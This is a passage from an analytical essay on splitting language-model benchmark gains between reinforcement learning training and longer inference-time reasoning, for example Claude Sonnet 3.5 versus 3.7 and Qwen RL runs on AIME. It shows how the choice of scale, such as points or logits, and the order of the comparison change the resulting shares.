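When inference compute is used for consensus voting, the ratio is below 1 on every scale, which means that a tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. This is the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

Ranking 1,000 attempts is the clearest case of the scale deciding the result. A tenfold increase in compute used this way looks less than half as effective as a tenfold increase in RL compute when measured in percentage points, but about 30 percent more effective on the log-error scale. The results differ because the RL line stops at 66 percent and the repeated attempts start at 74. The ranges don't overlap, so the ratio depends entirely on how much a percentage point near the top counts relative to one in the middle.

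### Looking for a second pair of curves

A fair test of Ord's ratio needs an RL curve and an inference curve for the same model on the same exam, with compute on both axes. Such pairs are rare. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) charts both for competition mathematics but doesn't give their values in the text. For Muse Spark, Meta measured RL in training steps, tested the model on an unnamed set of held-out problems, and scaled inference by adding agents that work in parallel.

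On Codeforces, a programming contest site that gives competitors Elo-style ratings, OpenAI's o1 scored 1673. Further RL on programming problems raised its rating to 1807, and generating many solutions and filtering them raised it to 2214. RL therefore added 134 points and inference added 407, on a scale with no ceiling. But OpenAI did not publish the compute behind either gain, so we can't calculate how fast the rating rises with either kind of compute.

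The best available comparison uses two sets of AIME results for Qwen3-14B from Cheng and colleagues: straight-line fits of score against the log of RL GPU-hours (C), and the share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts. On the 2024 exam, the run trained only on mathematics gained 5.66 points per unit of ln C, or 13.0 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Before RL, the model solved 15.7 percent of problems with one attempt and 32.3 percent with four, a gain of 27.7 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The gain from repeated attempts is therefore 2.1 times the gain from RL.

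The table repeats this calculation for the 2025 exam and for the run that also trained on programming. The two "before RL" columns use the inference curve of the model before RL training, with enough attempts to cover roughly the same scores as the RL curve. The mathematics-only run needs 4 attempts and the mixed run needs 16. The "after RL" columns use the trained model's first four attempts, which is closer to Ord's method, since OpenAI's inference chart presumably describes a trained o1.

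| Run and exam | Before RL, points | Before RL, logits | After RL, points | After RL, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics and programming, AIME 2024 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Mathematics and programming, AIME 2025 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The choice of scale makes little difference when the two curves cover the same range of scores, but it can matter a lot when they don't. In the first row, the RL curve covers about 14 to 33 percent and the trained model's inference curve covers 33 to 54 percent, where the same gain in logits adds more percentage points. The ratio is 2.6 in percentage points, which implies that 100 times more inference is worth 190,000 times more RL. In logits it is 1.9, which implies only 5,900 times more. This is the same distortion that occurs near the ceiling,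 except that here it comes from low scores.

The mathematics-only run agrees well with Ord's factor of 2, for a much smaller model with far less RL.

That agreement is weaker than it looks because the inference scores assume a perfect checker. Without one, the inference slopes would be shallower and the ratios lower. The mixed run is another reason for caution. Its ratio on the 2024 exam is only 1.4, which would make 100 times more inference worth about 500 times more RL.

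These runs also help test the suggestion by Ord and a reader that RL looks inefficient because answers grow longer during training. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same lines against training steps and got slopes about 1.4 times as steep as those against GPU-hours. On the 2024 exam, counting steps instead of GPU-hours lowers the mathematics-only run's ratio from 2.1 to 1.5. Longer answers therefore seem to account for a factor of about 1.4 here, less than the factor of 2 that the growth in DeepSeek-R1's answers would imply.

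### When RL changes the inference curve

A single ratio is accurate only if RL shifts the inference curve sideways without changing its shape. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found a case where this is far from true. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, giving no reward to answers cut off by the limit, and then tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with limits from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens.

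| Token limit in the test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model scored 50.4 percent with a limit of 8,000 tokens. By interpolation between the rows, the untrained model would need a limit of about 23,000 to match that, so the RL was equivalent to nearly 3 times as much inference. At 16,000 tokens, it was equivalent to only 1.6 times as much. From 32,000 tokens on, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one. The researchers saw the same crossover in all 18 of their main mathematics runs, which covered three families of small models.

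The published results do not include accuracy at different amounts of RL compute, so they give no slope ratio. The untrained model's curve is unusually steep, rising 77 points per order of magnitude between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. Much of that steepness reflects whether the model finished its answers, since it ran out of tokens on 95 percent of them at the 8,000-token limit.

The reversal depends on the training setup. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, whose easier problems need less reasoning, its deficit at 64,000 tokens was 7 points instead of 22, and its gain at 8,000 tokens was 12 points instead of 41.

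## Dividing one model's gain between RL training and longer reasoning

Researchers use percentages to divide a single improvement between two causes, for example by crediting 82 percent of a model's gain to longer reasoning and the rest to RL training. These percentages depend on the scale used to measure the gain and on which of the two changes comes first in the calculation.

### Ord's split

A few weeks before publishing the slope comparison, Ord divided Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain between RL training and longer reasoning in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. This division requires scores for the reasoning model and for the model its RL training started from. Anthropic has not named the starting model, so Ord assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

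Developers can set how long Sonnet 3.7 thinks before answering, or turn the thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the model is the same at every setting, so scores at different lengths belong to one inference curve. Ord plotted these scores against the logarithm of the number of output tokens, drew a straight trend line, and extended it back to the length of Sonnet 3.5's shorter answers. At that length, the gap between the line and Sonnet 3.5's score is the gain from RL. The rise along the line from that length to Sonnet 3.7's longer answers is the gain from longer reasoning.

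In Epoch AI's data on MATH level 5, a set of hard high school competition problems, Sonnet 3.5 scored 57 percent with answers averaging 451 tokens. Sonnet 3.7 scored 68 percent with 823 tokens with thinking off, and 91 percent with 13,667 tokens with a 64,000-token budget. A line through the two Sonnet 3.7 results rises 18.9 points per order of magnitude in tokens. Extending it down to 451 tokens, which is 0.26 orders of magnitude below 823, gives 68 - 0.26 × 18.9, or 63 percent. The gain at equal length is therefore 6 points (57 to 63), and the gain from longer reasoning is 28 (63 to 91).

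The last three columns of the table give Ord's published results.

| Test | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7, thinking off | Sonnet 3.7, 64,000-token budget | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 57% | 68% | 91% | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 66% | 77% | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 22% | 58% | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

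A line through only the two Sonnet 3.7 results gives shares of 82, 58 and 94 percent. These differ slightly from Ord's shares, probably because Ord fitted the line to more settings.

If Sonnet 3.7 also started from a better base model, the gain at equal length includes that improvement. As Ord pointed out, RL's share would then be even smaller.

### Epoch AI's estimate of half each

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had already compared the same two models and credited about half of the gain to RL training and half to longer reasoning. It measured the gain in pre-training compute instead of points. It fitted a sigmoid relating pre-training compute to test scores, then used the curve to estimate how much more compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. For Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, the central estimate was about 10 times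 more, within a range of 1 to 100 times.

The gains from RL training and longer reasoning multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times from each. Epoch AI found the split by comparing Sonnet 3.7's gain over Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode off and on.

Even with its thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 writes about twice as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI mentioned this as a reason for caution but still attributed the whole gain with thinking off to training. Ord uses a trend line to attribute part of that gain to longer reasoning. Without this adjustment, longer reasoning would account for 68, 50 and 72 percent of the gain in points, based on the scores in the table. Those shares are noticeably closer to half than the adjusted ones.

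The shares also depend on the unit used to measure the gain. If accuracy follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent against the logarithm of pre-training compute, each share is the same in log compute as in logits. In logits, the unadjusted shares are 77, 54 and 57 percent. Much of the disagreement with Ord therefore comes from how the two analyses treat the longer answers produced with thinking off, though Epoch AI called its own estimates highly uncertain.

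### The shares on other scales

On Mock AIME, the trend line comes close to zero, where Ord preferred a sigmoid to a straight line. He added, however, that the gain at equal length is still substantially smaller "no matter what kind of sigmoid we fit". As a check, the next table redraws the line through the two Sonnet 3.7 results on each scale, extends it to Sonnet 3.5's answer length, and calculates the share of the gain from longer reasoning. The bracketed figures omit the extension and credit RL with the whole step from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off.

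| Scale | MATH level 5 | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 82% (68%) | 58% (50%) | 94% (72%) |
| Logit | 93% (77%) | 63% (54%) | 75% (57%) |
| Log-error | 99% (81%) | 68% (58%) | 103% (79%) |
| Log accuracy | 76% (62%) | 53% (46%) | 64% (49%) |

With the extended line, longer reasoning accounts for more than half of the gain in every case. The bracketed figures are minimums for any trend that passes through the two results and never falls as answers get longer, because on such a trend Sonnet 3.7 can't score higher at Sonnet 3.5's length than it did with thinking off. Ord's remark therefore holds up well for Mock AIME in points, since longer reasoning accounts for at least 36 of the 50 points whatever sigmoid one fits. The conclusion is weakest on GPQA Diamond, where the minimum is half the gain.

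The 103 percent comes from a line that puts Sonnet 3.7 at 6 percent on Mock AIME when its answers are as long as Sonnet 3.5's, which is below the 8 percent Sonnet 3.5 scored. RL could have made short answers slightly worse, but more likely a straight line on the log-error scale is the wrong shape at low scores.

The choice of scale also changes which test appears to depend most on longer reasoning. It is Mock AIME when gains are measured in percentage points, but MATH level 5 when they are measured in logits. Logits give more weight to gains near 0 and 100 percent. They therefore increase the share credited to longer reasoning on MATH level 5, where it produces the climb towards 91 percent, and the share credited to RL on Mock AIME, where it produces the first gains above 8 percent.

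On Mock AIME, the share differs between percentage points and logits mostly because the extended line has a different shape. At Sonnet 3.5's answer length, a line that is straight in percent gives a score of 11 percent, and one that is straight in logits gives 15 percent. Keeping the first line and only converting its scores to logits lowers the share from 94 to 87 percent. Redrawing the line to be straight in logits lowers it further, to 75 percent.

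The gains at equal length are also small enough for noise to matter. Epoch AI ran Sonnet 3.5 on GPQA Diamond 16 times and reported a mean of 55 percent, give or take 3 points. Changing that score by 3 points in either direction moves the share in points from 58 percent to 51 or 68. Test settings can matter more. Epoch AI noted that the model's developer had claimed 65 percent on the same test, which is slightly above the trend line at Sonnet 3.5's answer length. Using that score would eliminate the gain at equal length, but mixing scores from different settings would not be a fair comparison.

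According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, the last of the three tests has 45 problems written by students on an olympiad training programme. Each problem is worth 2.2 points, so the gain at equal length is less than two problems. If Sonnet 3.5 had averaged one problem fewer, longer reasoning's share would be 90 percent in points and 66 percent in logits; with one problem more, it would be 98 percent in points and 83 percent in logits. The logit scale, which corrects for the floor, is again more sensitive to such a change.

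### Which change comes first

Even on an agreed scale, the shares of the gain credited to RL training and longer reasoning can depend on which is counted first. In a hypothetical example, RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3 and longer reasoning multiplies them by 9.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 50% |
| After RL | 25% | 75% |

The total gain is 65 points. If RL comes first, it adds 15 points and longer reasoning adds the other 50, or 77 percent of the total. If longer reasoning comes first, it adds 40 points, or 62 percent, and RL adds 25. The gains from making each change alone would sum to 55 points, so the other 10 appear only when a model has both. Both calculations include those 10 points in the gain from whichever change comes second.

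In logits, RL adds 1.10 and longer reasoning adds 2.20 whichever comes first, so longer reasoning accounts for two-thirds of the gain. The shares are the same in either order only because each change in this example multiplies the odds by a constant factor. If the four scores were 10, 50, 30 and 70 percent instead, RL would add 20 points at either length, and the shares in points would not depend on the order. The shares in logits would depend on it, because RL would multiply the odds by 3.9 for short answers and by 2.3 for long ones.

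Ord's method measures the gain from RL first, then the gain from longer reasoning. Reversing the order requires the score Sonnet 3.5 would get if it reasoned for 13,667 tokens, which Epoch AI's data don't include. If the extra reasoning didn't help Sonnet 3.5, its score on MATH level 5 would stay at 57 percent, and the reversed order would attribute all 34 points of the gain to RL.

That extreme is plausible, since Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL helps largely by making longer chains of thought productive. Most of the 28 points may therefore need both changes, so it makes little sense to attribute them to one or the other.

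Putting RL first suits a question about running costs. A company that did the RL training but kept answers at their old length would get about 6 of the 34 points on MATH level 5, and would have to pay for answers 30 times as long to get the rest. That supports Ord's concern about the cost of each use. But it doesn't show that RL contributed little, or that Sonnet 3.5 could have gained the other 28 points just by writing more. The split also can't confirm the slope ratio of about 2 from the o1 and o3 charts, because it doesn't involve the amount of RL compute.

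"Longer reasoning" can also mean different things in different comparisons. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also write more because they now take on larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. It uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. In the Claude comparison, both models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens were extra spending per question. The distinction matters more for claims about recent AI progress in general, where the tasks have grown.

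### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the first invented example, RL and answer length interact in points but not in logits. The psychologist Loftus (1978) explained in *On interpretation of interactions* when such an interaction reflects something about the world and when it depends on the scale.

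The main example is an experiment on forgetting, in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Even if the share of correct answers drops more in the second condition, people may not be forgetting faster there. The experimenter wants to know about the quality of the stored information, and the probability of recall may not rise in proportion to it. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it.

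*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two changes are the same size in km/h but not in minutes, and both units describe the drives correctly.

If we know only that the true scale keeps scores in the same order, we can safely interpret an interaction only when the lines cross, or at least touch, on a chart with either factor on the horizontal axis. To interpret any other interaction, we need to know the exact curve relating scores to the true scale, or at least which way it bends over the range of the data. Loftus noted that knowing the curve is S-shaped isn't enough, because an S-curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another. When both factors have an effect, finding no interaction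 is no safer to interpret, because another scale could create one.

Researchers often overlook this. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one volume of a journal on ageing, and only four crossed. Of the 100 people they surveyed, mostly psychology students and researchers, only four recognised a removable interaction.

Lines that touch are a special case. If longer answers did nothing for Sonnet 3.5, its two scores would be equal, and no monotone transform could separate them. Sonnet 3.7's scores would still differ, so the interaction would be real. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable", because an experiment can rarely prove that two scores are exactly equal. Near a floor or ceiling, a real difference can easily be too small to detect. For example, a model that scores 1 percent with both short and long answers may have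 improved considerably in logits.

With three levels of each factor, a further test can rule out every scale even when no lines cross. The table uses Loftus's invented numbers, relabeled to match RL and answer length.

| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most RL | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Some RL | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Least RL | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that on some scale each score is the sum of an RL effect and a length effect. The most RL with medium answers (70 percent) beats some RL with long answers (65), so

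most + medium > some + long

Some RL with short answers (45 percent) beats the least RL with medium answers (35), so

some + short > least + medium

Adding the two lines and cancelling "some" and "medium" from both sides gives

most + short > least + long

But the table has 50 percent for the first combination and 55 for the second. Therefore, no scale can make the two effects additive, and the shares will depend on the order whichever scale is used. If the bottom-right score were 40 percent, the data would pass the test, and Loftus notes that a suitable scale could then remove the interaction.

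A developer with saved versions of a model from three stages of RL could run this test on nine scores. The scores would need to be precise, because the violation here is only 5 points, or about two problems on Mock AIME.

### What no rescaling can reverse

On all three tests, Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off beat Sonnet 3.5, and thinking improved it further. Both results hold on every scale. The claim that longer reasoning provided most of the gain depends on the scale, because it compares the sizes of two separate intervals, such as 57 to 63 percent and 63 to 91 percent. A transform that stretched the first interval enough would reverse the result. None of the four scales in the table above does so with the extended line, which is good reason to accept the claim, but it still relies on a judgement about which scales are reasonable.

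Comparing the models at equal scores would avoid that judgement, but we can't do this directly from the data. Sonnet 3.7's lowest score is above Sonnet 3.5's on every test, so we would have to extend Sonnet 3.7's trend line to estimate how many tokens it needs to match Sonnet 3.5. On Mock AIME, Sonnet 3.5 uses 1.3 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.7 would need if the line is straight in percent, and 3.6 times as many if it is straight in logits.

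Crossing curves give firmer conclusions, as in a well-known comparison by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before and after RL, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models with RL were ahead with one attempt, but the models without it overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

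RL raised the score at one attempt and lowered it at 128, so the curves cross. They would still cross on a logit scale, or any other scale that preserves the order of the scores, though the size of each change would differ.

Lucky guesses could also produce a crossing, because a model that makes many attempts has more chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained one for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern, though the same check on AIME covered only a few problems.

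The crossing may depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RL has nothing to reward on problems the model never solves, and that a suitable curriculum can take a model past its previous limit. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the trained models also stayed ahead on BoxNet at 1,024 attempts.

RL raised the AIME score of the small Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained at a limit of 8,000 tokens but lowered it at 32,000, so the scores with and without RL cross as reasoning gets longer. The score rises 47.3 points from the model without RL at 8,000 tokens to the model with RL at 32,000. Longer reasoning accounts for 13 percent of that gain if RL is counted first, and 119 percent if longer reasoning is counted first, because RL then lowers the score. In logits the two shares are 10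 and 115 percent, so changing the scale hardly narrows the difference.
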